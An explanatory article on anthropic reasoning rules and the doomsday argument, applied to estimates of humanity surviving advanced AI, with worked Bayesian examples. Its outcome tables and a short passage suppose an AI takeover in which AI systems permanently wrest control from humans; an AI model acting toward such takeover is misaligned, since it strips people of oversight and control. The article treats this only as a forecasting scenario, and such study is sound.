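# How anthropic assumptions change estimates of humanity's odds of surviving advanced AI

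## What rules have been proposed for reasoning from the fact that one exists?

Anthropic reasoning takes into account that observers can only find themselves in places and times that contain observers. The physicist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Carter later regretted the term because the principle concerns intelligent observers of any kind, not humans in particular. The word is unrelated to the company Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

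Much of the literature on anthropic reasoning deals with cosmology, but a smaller part deals with the human future and bears on the debate over advanced AI. People who estimate humanity's chance of surviving AI systems more capable than humans usually consider technical and political questions, such as how hard it is to make such systems safe and how careful their builders will be. Anthropic arguments add other facts: people alive today come very early in human history if it turns out to be long, no past disaster has killed everyone, and astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. How much these facts should change an estimate depends on what a person may infer from their own existence, and the rules that philosophers, physicists and statisticians have proposed for this contradict one another.

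### Evidence as a multiplier

The rules all use Bayesian inference, the standard method of revising probabilities with new evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds, the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities. One starts with the prior odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives "Bayes factor" as another name for this ratio.

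Suppose one patient in a hundred has a disorder, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of those who do not. A positive result is ten times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, so it moves the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

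Likelihoods are miscalculated when one ignores how the evidence was obtained. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, mentions the telephone poll, which cannot reveal the opinions of people without telephones. Such a poll also cannot show how many people own a telephone, since every respondent will have one whether telephones are universal or rare. An observer selection effect is a filter of this kind in which data can be obtained only if someone exists to observe them. The inhabitants of a planet will always find that it can support life, even if such planets are extremely rare.

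So much is common ground. The dispute begins when two hypotheses both guarantee that somebody exists and disagree about how many.

### Ten rooms and a coin

In one thought experiment, a building has ten rooms that are identical inside and numbered on the outside of their doors. A fair coin toss determines how many people are created there. If the coin lands heads, one person is created, in room 1, and if it lands tails, ten people are created, one in each room. Everyone knows this set-up. An occupant first estimates the chance that the coin landed heads, and then learns that they are in room 1.

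The self-sampling assumption (SSA), formulated by Bostrom, says to reason as if one were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in one's reference class. The reference class is the set of observers among whom one might have found oneself, and its membership is disputed. Bostrom supports the rule with a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. Hardly anyone objects, because the number of prisoners is fixed. When a coin toss decides how many observers exist, that number is uncertain. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011) gives a clearer version of the rule for this case, with two steps. One first gives each possible world the probability an outsider would give it, then treats oneself as a random pick within each world.

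In the ten-room case, with the occupants as the reference class, the occupant gives heads a probability of 1/2, as an outsider would. The occupant then learns that they are in room 1, which was certain if the coin fell heads and had a 1/10 chance if it fell tails. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds on heads go from 1:1 to 10:1, and the probability rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's own situation they contain. Armstrong describes it as reasoning as if one were randomly selected from all the observers who, for all one knows, might exist, not only those who do. Bostrom named the assumption but rejects it. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends it and credits its first discussion to the philosopher Dennis Dieks. In the coin example, ten people are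 in the occupant's position if the coin lands tails and one if it lands heads, so before the occupant learns the room number, the odds on heads are 1:10, a probability of 1/11, or 9%. Learning that it is room 1 favours heads by the same factor of 10 as before, which brings the odds back to 1:1.

Both rules therefore give the room number the same weight as evidence, and their final answers differ only because they give different weight to the fact that one exists. Olum compares existing to being called for an experiment that will use either few or many people from a very large pool. SIA treats existing like being picked from the pool at random, which gives a person good reason to think the experiment is large. SSA treats it like being called after being promised a place in advance, which gives no information about the experiment's size.

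Larger numbers widen the gap. In Olum's own version, there are ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and the occupant learns that their room is one of the first ten. This raises the chance of heads from 50% to 99% under SSA and from 1% to 50% under SIA. Replacing the rooms with places in the order of human births gives the structure of the doomsday argument, which holds that our early birth rank makes an early end to humanity more likely.

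### The reference class, and how it cancels

The answer of 1/2 under SSA depended on a choice that was easy to miss, namely that the reference class held the occupants and nobody else. Neal shows in general terms what such a choice does. Take two hypotheses, A and B, that are equally probable beforehand. Let $C$ be the reference class and $D$ the set of observers who have exactly the same data as oneself, and write $|C|_A$ for the number of observers in $C$ if A is true. Then SSA gives

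$$P(A\mid D)=\frac{|D|_A/|C|_A}{|D|_A/|C|_A+|D|_B/|C|_B}$$

What counts is the share of the reference class that has one's data. A different class has a different size, and in general the answer changes with it. To get SIA, one first multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it puts in the class:

$$P(A\mid D)=\frac{|C|_A\,(|D|_A/|C|_A)}{|C|_A\,(|D|_A/|C|_A)+|C|_B\,(|D|_B/|C|_B)}=\frac{|D|_A}{|D|_A+|D|_B}$$

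The size of the class cancels out, so only the number of observers with one's own data matters. The class only has to include everyone who could have had those data.

The ten-room example shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Suppose the coin and rooms stay the same, but the building also has 90 caretakers, who exist however the coin lands and know that they are caretakers. If they belong to the reference class, the occupants make up 1 in 91 of it on heads and 10 in 100 on tails. Under SSA, an occupant's probability of heads is then 10/101, or about 10%, instead of 50%. After the occupant learns that they are in room 1, it is 52% instead of 91%. Under SIA, the figures remain 9% and 50%. Including many bystanders in the reference class therefore brings SSA's estimates close to SIA's.

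Neal finds the same drift in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle in which Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. If the reference class contains only Beauty's wakings, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. Neal then adds a companion, the Prince, who wakes twice in either case. Including the Prince's wakings in the class changes Beauty's answer to 2/5, and including all human wakings changes it to roughly 1/3, the SIA answer. Neal takes this sensitivity as a reason to give up SSA, since the choice of reference class reflects no belief about the world. Bostrom compares that choice to the choice of a prior, which many people accept as partly subjective.

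The sources use the label "SIA" in two ways. Bostrom uses it only for the weighting step, which favours hypotheses with many observers and can be added to SSA. Neal does the same, writing "SSA+SIA" for the combination and "SSA−SIA" for self-sampling without the weighting. Armstrong calls the combination simply SIA and describes this as the most common usage in discussions, though some new papers still use the older, narrower sense. In what follows, SIA means the combination and SSA means self-sampling without the extra weight.

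### Conditioning on everything one remembers

Neal, a statistician, regards SSA and SIA as ad hoc and proposes to replace both with the ordinary statistical principle of using all the evidence. An occupant of a room knows far more than "I am an observer in a room". The occupant remembers a particular childhood, has a particular opinion of rice pudding and may see a fly crawling up the wall. Under Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), one conditions on the fact that someone with exactly these memories exists, but not on which observer one is. That last piece of information is "indexical", meaning that it is expressed with words like "I", "here" and "now".

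The amount of detail a person conditions on changes the result, as one of Neal's examples shows. An experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand, and each subject flips a coin three times in a separate room. One subject gets heads, tails, tails. If that subject conditions only on somebody having got this sequence, twenty subjects are about 7.4 times as probable as one. That figure is too low, because in a large group several people are likely to get the sequence, and the extra ones add nothing to the fact that somebody did. Once the subject includes age, hair colour, schooling and taste in music, the description is so specific that almost certainly at most one person fits it. Each additional subject then adds an equal chance that such a person exists, so twenty subjects are almost exactly twenty times as probable as one.

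This is also why FNC usually agrees with SIA. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given observer has precisely these memories. Among $N$ observers, the probability that at least one has them is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\approx N\varepsilon$$

so the likelihood grows in proportion to the number of observers, as the SIA weighting does. In the ten rooms it is ε on heads and about 10ε on tails, which puts heads at 1/11. After the news about room 1, only the person in room 1 could have the memories in question. The probability is ε either way, and heads stands at 1/2. No reference class entered the calculation.

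This agreement depends on an approximation that holds only while $N\varepsilon$ is small, that is, while an exact double is unlikely to exist. If ε were as large as 1/10, the ratio between tails and heads would be about 6.5 instead of 10. If the machine made perfect duplicates with identical experiences, somebody with these memories would certainly exist whether the coin landed heads or tails, and FNC would give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after the news. The same thing happens in a universe so vast that every possible set of memories occurs somewhere. Neal therefore restricts the main argument to universes that are large, but not large enough for this to happen.

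### Putting the sampling back

Neal also remarked that one could recover SSA from FNC by supposing that each person has a unique "essence" besides memories, and conditioning on having that essence too. He called this "Full Indexical Conditioning" and set it aside as mystical. Twenty years later, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, developed a method under the same name that does not use essences.

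Full indexical conditioning (FIC) is to condition on two things at once: that someone with one's memories exists, and that one is that particular observer among all those in the reference class. Brewer and colleagues call the reasoner Alice and write the likelihood as a product:

$$P(\text{Alice exists and is selected})=P(\text{Alice exists})\times P(\text{Alice is selected}\mid\text{Alice exists})$$

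The first factor is the one FNC uses. The second is an SSA-style sampling factor, normally 1 divided by the number of observers in the class. Brewer and colleagues suggest picturing a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories, but who cannot predict which of the world's observers will use it. The sampling factor therefore doesn't require belief in a literal lottery of souls.

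In the ten rooms, with the occupants as the class, the product before the news is ε × 1 on heads and 10ε × 1/10 on tails. These are equal, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. After the news, the existence factor is ε in both cases, because only one room fits the news, while the sampling factor is still 1 on heads and 1/10 on tails. The probability of heads therefore rises to 10/11. SSA gives the same figures, but FIC adds a derivation from the full evidence and an explicit penalty on hypotheses under which probably nobody would exist.

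| Rule | Chance of heads, number unknown | After "room 1" | The same two figures with 90 caretakers in the reference class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 91% | 10%, then 52% |
| SIA | 9% | 50% | 9%, then 50% |
| FNC | 9% | 50% | no reference class |
| FIC | 50% | 91% | 10%, then 52% |

The last column bears on Brewer and colleagues' claim that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions, so long as the class is large enough for the question. Their leading example is a woman born in Wales who wonders how the populations of Wales and the United States compare. Her birth is evidence about Wales's share of the two countries' combined population. If she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, her birth becomes evidence about Wales's share of that larger population. Brewer and colleagues show that the two calculations are consistent when everything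 is written as proportions. A class that is too small does cause problems. If Alice's class contains only Alice, the sampling factor becomes 1 and FIC reduces to FNC.

The argument works for proportions, such as the Welsh share, but not for the coin, which determines how many people exist. Both classes, with and without the caretakers, include every possible occupant, yet the chance of heads changes from 50% to 10%. Questions about the human future are more like the coin, because they concern how many people will ever exist. Anyone who applies FIC to them still has to decide who belongs in the class. There is a separate and much older debate about whether there are good grounds for preferring one of the four rules.

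### Four outcomes behind the word "doom"

Worked examples about humanity tend to have two outcomes, like the coin toss. Neal's illustration of the doomsday argument, for instance, allows for either 100 billion humans in total, because the species soon destroys itself, or 100 trillion, because it settles the galaxy. Using two outcomes is a fair simplification for a danger like an asteroid but a poor one for AI, because the end of human control could also start a very large machine civilisation. For AI, at least four outcomes need separate probabilities.

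| Outcome | Do humans stay in control? | Do many more observers follow? | Does anything spread through space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | no | no | no |
| AI takeover followed by expansion | no | only if the machines count as observers | yes |
| Human-directed expansion | yes | yes | yes |
| Survival without expansion | yes | depends on how long it lasts | no |

An AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control from humans, might also never spread beyond Earth. From a distance, such a takeover would be hard to tell from extinction.

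People who talk about "doom" from AI generally mean the first two rows. Anthropic evidence bears instead on how many observers there will be, or on whether civilisations spread, and neither of these determines who is in charge. Suppose that some evidence is ten times as likely if no expansion follows as if it does, and that a forecaster gives each of the four outcomes 25%. After the update, extinction and quiet survival stand at about 45% each and the two kinds of expansion at about 5% each. The forecaster now thinks expansion through space is much less likely, but the probability of doom is still 50%.

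The probability of doom stays at 50% because of the even split. A second forecaster also starts with doom at 50%, but puts 40% on takeover with expansion and 10% on extinction, leaving the other two outcomes at 25% each. The same evidence lowers this forecaster's probability of doom to 34%. If the forecaster had instead put 10% on takeover with expansion and 40% on extinction, it would rise to 60%.

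## Does our early place in human history make extinction soon more likely?

The doomsday argument treats a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births, as evidence about how many humans there will ever be. According to Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Brandon Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first published it in 1989.

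Ćirković explains the argument with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You do not know which is which, and you draw ball number 7 from one of them. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the million-ball urn. The draw multiplies the odds that you chose the ten-ball urn by 100,000, so if the odds were even before the draw, the probability that you chose the ten-ball urn is now 99.999%.

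Carter and Leslie replace the balls with people and the urns with possible histories of humanity. They start with ordinary prior probabilities for $N$, the total number of humans who will ever live, based on whatever is known about wars, asteroids or new technology. They then apply SSA, with all humans past, present and future as the reference class. This treats a person as equally likely to have been any of the $N$ humans, so the chance of having a particular birth rank $r$ is $1/N$ if at least $r$ people ever live, and zero otherwise.

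Finally, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each total by this likelihood. Nobody objects to the first result, which is that totals smaller than one's own rank are ruled out. The dispute is about the second, which is that the remaining totals lose weight in proportion to their size. If that reduction is sound, people who have judged every known danger correctly are still too optimistic. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* calls this a shocking claim to draw from such seemingly weak premises.

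One objection is that future people do not exist yet, so nobody can be a random pick from a group that includes them. Ćirković replies that physics makes almost no distinction between past and future, and that on "B-theories" of time future people are as real as past ones. This answers the objection, but it gives no reason to regard oneself as a random pick.

### The same birth rank under four rules

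Suppose the total number of humans ever born will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and a forecaster who has studied the known dangers assigns a 10% probability to the smaller total. The prior odds on it are then 1:9. The forecaster's birth rank is about 100 billion, which is possible under either total.

Under SSA, the forecaster's exact rank is 1,000 times as likely if the smaller total is right as it is if the larger one is. The odds in favor of the smaller total become 1,000:9, and its probability rises from 10% to 99.1%. The forecaster would still think the larger total more likely only if they had started out more than 99.9% sure of it.

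SIA adds a step before this one. The longer history contains 1,000 times as many people whom the forecaster might have been, so the odds on the smaller total are 1:9,000 before the forecaster considers their rank. Considering the rank multiplies those odds by 1,000, which brings them back to 1:9, or a probability of 10%. Olum shows that the two adjustments cancel exactly whatever the totals are. Some people find the first adjustment absurd. In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) remarks that nobody starts out thinking a galactic future is 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100 and then corrects this on learning what year it is.

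FNC keeps the estimate at 10% without such a step. The forecaster's memories include their birth rank, which works like the news about room 1 because both histories contain exactly one person with that rank. The chance ε that someone has these memories is therefore the same in both histories.

FIC starts from the same ε but multiplies it by the chance of being that person among all humans, which is 1/(2×10¹¹) if there are 2×10¹¹ humans in total and 1/(2×10¹⁴) if there are 2×10¹⁴. The first chance is 1,000 times the second, so the result is again 99.1%. Brewer and colleagues add that leaving the rank out of the description of a person's memories would introduce a factor of $N$, as under SIA, but including the rank would cancel it.

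Brewer and colleagues say the $1/N$ factor mildly reduces the probability of very high totals, but the reduction grows as the total gets further above the number of births so far. Lacki works through a prior that gives equal probability to every tenfold range of totals. After the update, the chance that the total exceeds some number $N$ is roughly $r/N$, where $r$ is the number of births so far. Humanity then has about an even chance of at least doubling $r$, but only about one chance in a thousand of multiplying it by at least a thousand.

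### Counting years instead of births

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, published in *Nature*, the astrophysicist Richard Gott (1993) gives a different version that uses elapsed time and no prior probabilities. If there is nothing special about the present moment, there is a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of humanity's lifetime has passed, which would make the time left between 1/39 and 39 times the time elapsed. Taking the age of *Homo sapiens* as 200,000 years, Gott concludes in a popular account that the species will last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million.

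This calculation uses neither the forecaster's 10% nor any evidence about nuclear weapons or AI. Counting years is a poor substitute for counting births. At about 140 million births a year, the last thirty years account for about 4% of all humans ever born, but only 0.015% of the species' 200,000 years. In a growing population, a randomly chosen human is therefore much more likely to fall late in the population's history than a randomly chosen year is.

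Lacki's title comes from a parody of Gott's reasoning. A teacher argues from Copernicus's principle that we cannot be living at the exact middle of history. Since 109 billion people have been born, the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion. This inference is as valid as Gott's, but it is equally compatible with no future births and with many trillions. Ćirković reports that a consensus has gradually formed that Gott's version of the argument is inferior to Carter and Leslie's, which depends on the likelihood $1/N$ rather than on the choice of interval.

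### Which births count

Neal regards the choice of reference class as the biggest problem with the argument. It is unclear whether the class should include extinct human species or the other great apes. Even with the class fixed, the result depends on remote facts such as the population of ancient China. Neal calculates that discovering an extra 100 billion people had lived there would double the odds of colonising the galaxy. The class could also consist of intellectual communities instead of people. The past had many such communities and a spacefaring future might have just one, so treating ours as a random pick from them makes colonisation more likely.

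A reference class can also be defined by a recent event, such as everyone born since the invention of nuclear weapons. Few people belong to that class so far, so the doomsday argument would predict extinction very soon. In *Apocalypse Now?*, a defence of the argument, Simpson (2016) rejects such classes because they are chosen after the fact. People can always find a landmark in their recent past, but they cannot identify the future landmarks, such as the arrival of strong AI, that they just preceded.

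Brewer and colleagues try to dissolve the problem by nesting one class inside another. Let $N_S$ be the total number of *Homo sapiens* and $N_H$ the total for the whole genus *Homo*. Then

$$\frac{1}{N_H}=\frac{N_S}{N_H}\times\frac{1}{N_S}$$

A person's existence is evidence about the size of the genus, the size of the species and the species' share of the genus. One can run overlapping doomsday arguments for the species and the genus. A person's birth rank is higher in the genus than in the species, so the argument for the genus predicts a longer future.

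The two are consistent with each other but can give different answers to the same question. Suppose, for illustration, that earlier species of *Homo* contributed 2×10¹³ births. If the forecaster is a random pick from *Homo sapiens*, the probability of the smaller total for our species is 99%, as before. If the forecaster is a random pick from *Homo*, the class has 2.02×10¹³ members under the smaller total and 2.2×10¹⁴ under the larger, so the multiplier falls from 1,000 to about 11 and the probability falls to 55%. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that the two likelihoods differ by a factor equal to the species' share of the genus, which matters when the size of the species is in question. The class can also be extended to include machines that succeed humans, if they count as observers.

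Neal also applies the argument in reverse, counting people back from the last to die. In his example, an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you are alone on South Georgia, on the far side of the Earth from the impact. You will be the last human to die, so your "death rank" is 1. By doomsday logic, you should suspect that far fewer people have lived than the history books imply, and that someone faked the population statistics.

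Brewer and colleagues accept that the $1/N$ factor applies here but deny that it does any harm. They say a survivor could hardly know, in practice, that nobody else was left, but Neal's islander can work it out from a map. Their stronger reply is that we know much more about the past than about the future, and a firm prior can withstand the factor. Suppose the islander thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the records are faked and only 100 million people ever lived, instead of 100 billion. Being last raises that chance to about one in a thousand. They add that any statistical method misleads people who happen to get unusual data, and Simpson says the same about people at the extremes of any ranking. This defence creates a problem for the doomsday argument, because if humanity does last a very long time, we are the people with unusual data and the argument is misleading us.

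### Other civilisations, and Simpson's revival

The calculations so far left out observers elsewhere. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, apply SSA to a universe with many civilisations and put all their members in the reference class. If one knew what fraction of civilisations last a long time, an early birth rank would not change the odds that one's own will. Long-lived civilisations have more members, but every civilisation that reaches a given early rank has exactly one person at that rank. Someone who knew that 90% of civilisations last a long time could therefore be 90% confident that their own will. But the fraction is unknown, and an early rank makes it more likely that most civilisations end early. Knobe and colleagues call this "universal doomsday".

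Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, calculate how strong it is. If every value of the fraction is equally likely beforehand, and long-lived civilisations are $R$ times as large as short-lived ones, the chance of a long future is

$$\frac{1}{\ln R}-\frac{1}{R-1}$$

With $R$ at 1,000, as in the forecaster's case, a prior survival chance of 50% falls to 14%, and with $R$ at a million it falls to 7%. The traditional argument would cut it to 0.1% with $R$ at 1,000. These milder drops depend on the prior, though. Gerig and colleagues compare two priors that start with almost the same chance of survival but give different weight to the possibility of many separate threats. One leads to a survival chance of about 2%, the other to four in a million.

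This version applies only to dangers that civilisations have in common, as Neal also points out. It would raise the probability that advanced AI is hard for any species to control, but not the probability of a danger peculiar to politics on Earth.

SIA cancels the universal version too, as Neal notes, and as Gerig and colleagues also note. Simpson claims to have a version that survives SIA. In Simpson's model, planets are urns and their observers are balls, numbered from one in each urn. Someone pools all the balls and draws one, numbered $r$. For a fixed total number of balls, smaller urns mean more urns, and so more balls numbered $r$. The probability of drawing $r$ is therefore inversely proportional to the average urn size, so the draw favours small urns. The total number of balls drops out of the formula, so SIA's preference for universes with more observers doesn't affect the answer.

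This works only if the total number of observers in the universe doesn't depend on how large civilisations grow, so that if civilisations are 1,000 times larger on average, there are 1,000 times fewer of them. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose, using the forecaster's numbers, that all civilisations have either 2×10¹¹ or 2×10¹⁴ members, with a prior of 10% for the smaller size.

| What is held fixed | Civilisations if small | Civilisations if large | Probability of small, SSA | Probability of small, SIA |
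|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total observers, 2×10²⁰ | 1 billion | 1 million | 99% | 99% |
| Number of civilisations, 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 99% | 10% |

Each civilisation has one person at the forecaster's rank. In the first row, there are 1,000 times as many such people if civilisations are small, so SIA favours that hypothesis by a factor of 1,000. In the second row, the number is the same either way, so SIA does not change the prior. The second row's assumption is more natural because the number of civilisations depends on planets and biology, and most of that is settled before anyone knows how large each civilisation will become. Large civilisations might leave less room for others, but Simpson does not derive the thousandfold drop from any such process. Simpson argues that a given total could come equally well from one large group or from many small ones, but this only restates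 the assumption.

Simpson's forecast depends on the same assumption. It uses a power-law distribution of civilisation sizes, with no preferred scale for the smallest, which makes the probability of $N$ total births proportional to $1/N^2$. With about 100 billion births so far and 140 million more each year, this gives an extinction risk of roughly 0.2% a year this century. Simpson puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 13% and gives humanity an even chance of lasting another 700 years.

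If the number of civilisations is held fixed instead and SIA is kept, the probabilities are proportional to $1/N$, so they add up to 1 only with an upper limit on $N$. With a limit of 10²⁰ people, the risk by 2100 is about 0.5%. Simpson objects that SIA makes people absurdly confident that they belong to a civilisation whose size is close to whatever limit they choose. That is true of people who don't know their birth rank, but learning it removes the effect. The 0.5% still depends on an arbitrary limit, which is a good reason not to treat it as a forecast either. Neither figure is based on any information about actual dangers.

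Simpson also challenges sceptics to explain why a person's position in space should be typical but not their position in time. Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, answers that we have records of the past but none of the future, so we do not know the distribution in which our position is supposed to be typical. Simpson had tried to meet this point with the example of a person who knows only how many people were born to the south of them and uses that number to estimate how many were born to the north. The example removes the difference in knowledge, but under SIA, learning one's rank leaves the prior for the total unchanged whether people are ranked by latitude or by time, so the example cannot decide between the rules.

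### From a short future to an empty world

Lacki mainly objects that the $1/N$ factor penalises any hypothesis with many observers, including the hypothesis that other people are conscious. Solipsism is the belief that one is the only conscious being. If it is true, a random pick from all observers was certain to be you, whereas the chance was at most one in 10¹¹ if the roughly 100 billion people born so far were all conscious. Someone who initially gives solipsism one chance in a billion should therefore consider it 99% likely after applying SSA.

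The problem gets worse if one treats oneself as a random pick from moments of experience instead of whole lives, as Bostrom has proposed. Lacki assumes that each moment lasts 100 seconds and that the average lifespan over history is ten years. The reasoning then favours the view that only one's own present moment of experience exists by a factor of about 3×10¹⁷.

Brewer and colleagues concede part of this. They write that, under FIC, being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of conscious beings, and that solipsism is the hypothesis that best fits the evidence. They do not say how low one's prior for solipsism must be to avoid a solipsistic conclusion.

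Lacki offers a way to avoid favoring solipsism that works even for people who accept SSA. Lacki divides solipsism into versions according to whose life the only observer imagines living. If there are 10¹¹ such lives, each equally probable, the version with your life gets only 10⁻¹¹ of the prior for solipsism, and solipsism loses its advantage. The same method does not offset the doomsday argument's shift against a long human future, because long and short histories both contain a person at the forecaster's rank and cannot be divided in a comparable way. A defender of the doomsday argument can therefore avoid solipsism and keep the factor of 1,000.

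To reject the doomsday argument as well, Lacki needs the further principle that facts about which observer one is do not count directly as evidence about what the world contains. On this principle, the forecaster learns only that somebody has this birth rank, which was certain under either total number of humans. An outsider who drew a human at random could still use the $1/N$ factor.

### When the chances are known

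*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas, 2021) reaches a similar result with a different argument. It starts from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, that a person's confidence in an outcome should usually equal its known objective chance. For example, anyone who knows that a coin is fair should give heads a probability of 1/2. In the doomsday argument, the question is whether to apply the principle before or after learning one's birth rank.

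Defenders of the argument first match their confidence to the chances, then update on their birth rank. Thomas argues that the principle applies when a person's evidence picks out exactly one position in each possible history, as it does once they know their birth rank but not before. In Thomas's example, the total number of people who will ever live has a 50% chance of being 100 billion and a 50% chance of being 100 quadrillion. Someone who learns that they are the 70 billionth person should give each outcome 50%. On the forecaster's numbers, a known chance of 10% likewise stays at 10%.

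So before learning their rank, the person in Thomas's example should have been a million times as confident of the larger total. Thomas accepts this, reasoning that someone with no idea of their place in history is in such a strange position that a surprising answer should not be alarming. The figures match SIA's, but Thomas doubts SIA's usual justification, because each person may know that they exist without any evidence.

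Thomas's principle covers only known chances, and most disagreement about AI is over what the chance is. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 50%, we can use the principle to decide how confident to be in extinction if either figure is right. We need a further argument to show how birth rank bears on which figure is right.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case of this harder kind. People have built a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure that humanity survives for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure the digit. With the forecaster's two totals and equal prior odds, SSA makes it 99.9% likely that the digit is even, based only on the number of people born so far. Schwarz finds this conclusion unreasonable. The case resembles the question of whether a given method of controlling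 advanced AI would work, which may also have a definite answer that nobody yet knows.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view except SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. FNC also avoids the doomsday argument in the forecaster's case, but it does so by agreeing with SIA.

### Causes, dates and births

Even a forecaster who accepts the full factor of 1,000 learns nothing about which cause of extinction is more likely. Suppose the original 10% consisted of 6% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 1% for everything else, each leading to the same total number of births. SSA raises these to about 59%, 30% and 10%. AI is still twice as likely as pandemics to be the cause, so the argument gives no reason to move effort from one to the other.

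The date of extinction is almost as uncertain. With 100 billion people already born, a total of 200 billion would allow another 100 billion births, which would take about 700 years at the present birth rate. Simpson also points out that the limit applies to births, not years. If people lived almost indefinitely and had few children, humanity could have a very long future even with a small total, unless one counts moments of experience instead of people. A forecaster could therefore be 99% sure of the smaller total and still expect humans to keep control of AI and survive for a very long time in small numbers.

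## Who counts as an observer if machines succeed us?

The doomsday argument usually counts only humans. This makes no difference for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind, but AI systems might replace us and become far more numerous than humans ever were. If the reference class includes them, SSA counts strongly against a future in which they multiply, because almost every observer would then be a machine and we are not. If it excludes them, SSA can favour that same future, because human births would end early.

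Nobody knows how many machine minds there might be, but the number could be very large. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it. A population of digital minds could therefore grow as much in less than a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. The figure of 10²⁰ used here is only an illustration.

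### Four outcomes, counted two ways

Suppose the four outcomes described earlier contain the numbers of humans and machine minds in this table. The last two columns show the SSA likelihood, which is 1 divided by the size of the reference class, as a multiple of its value for extinction without successors.

| Outcome | Humans ever born | Machine minds | SSA, humans only | SSA, all minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
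| Extinction without successors | 2×10¹¹ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI takeover followed by expansion | 2×10¹¹ | 10²⁰ | 1 | 1 in 500 million |
| Human-directed expansion | 2×10¹⁴ | 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| Survival without expansion | 2×10¹² | 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

If only humans count as observers, extinction and takeover are equally likely to produce our evidence, because human births stop at the same point in both. SSA then favours takeover over long human futures but not over extinction. It also counts against an AI boom that leaves humans in charge, if the boom leads to many more human births. If all minds count, SSA penalises takeover and human-directed expansion about equally, because 200 trillion humans add very little to a population of 10²⁰ machines.

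If a forecaster starts with 25% on each of four outcomes, the probability of doom (extinction or takeover) rises to 95% if only humans count as observers and 91% if all minds do. The totals are close, but takeover makes up half of the 95% and almost none of the 91%.

The totals differ much more for someone who thinks that an AI able to end human control would almost certainly carry on without us. Suppose this forecaster puts 49% on takeover with expansion, 1% on extinction without successors and 25% on each of the other two outcomes. With no new evidence about AI, counting only humans raises the probability of doom from 50% to 95%. Counting all minds instead lowers it to 29%, with nearly all the remaining probability on survival without expansion.

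### Drawing the boundary

*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) defines an observer as any conscious agent. Its reference class contains all observers similar enough to us that we could have been any of them. Under these definitions, machine minds count only if they are conscious, and perhaps only if they also resemble us in other ways.

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, prefers the widest possible reference class, which includes every conscious observer in all of space and time. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (Pereira, 2020) argues that any narrower class needs an arbitrary cut-off. If such cut-offs were allowed, one could keep narrowing the class until every conscious thought had its own, and anthropic reasoning would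 become useless.

Bostrom's chapter *Observation Selection Theory* is more permissive, allowing the reference class to depend on what a person knows at the time. People who know they live early in human history may then exclude later observers, and the doomsday argument no longer forces them to expect an early end. But the class must include more than exact duplicates of oneself. In a large enough universe, somebody will make every possible observation, even if only by error. If we compared ourselves only with people who see exactly what we see, our observations could not favour one theory of such a universe over another. Within these limits, Bostrom allows rational people to disagree, so two of them could treat machine minds differently.

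Neal objects to any forecast that depends on whom we choose to count as an observer, and gives an example involving machines. Suppose our descendants will settle the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains. Someone who no longer counts them as human can escape the doomsday argument's pessimism about settling the galaxy, even though the expected events are the same.

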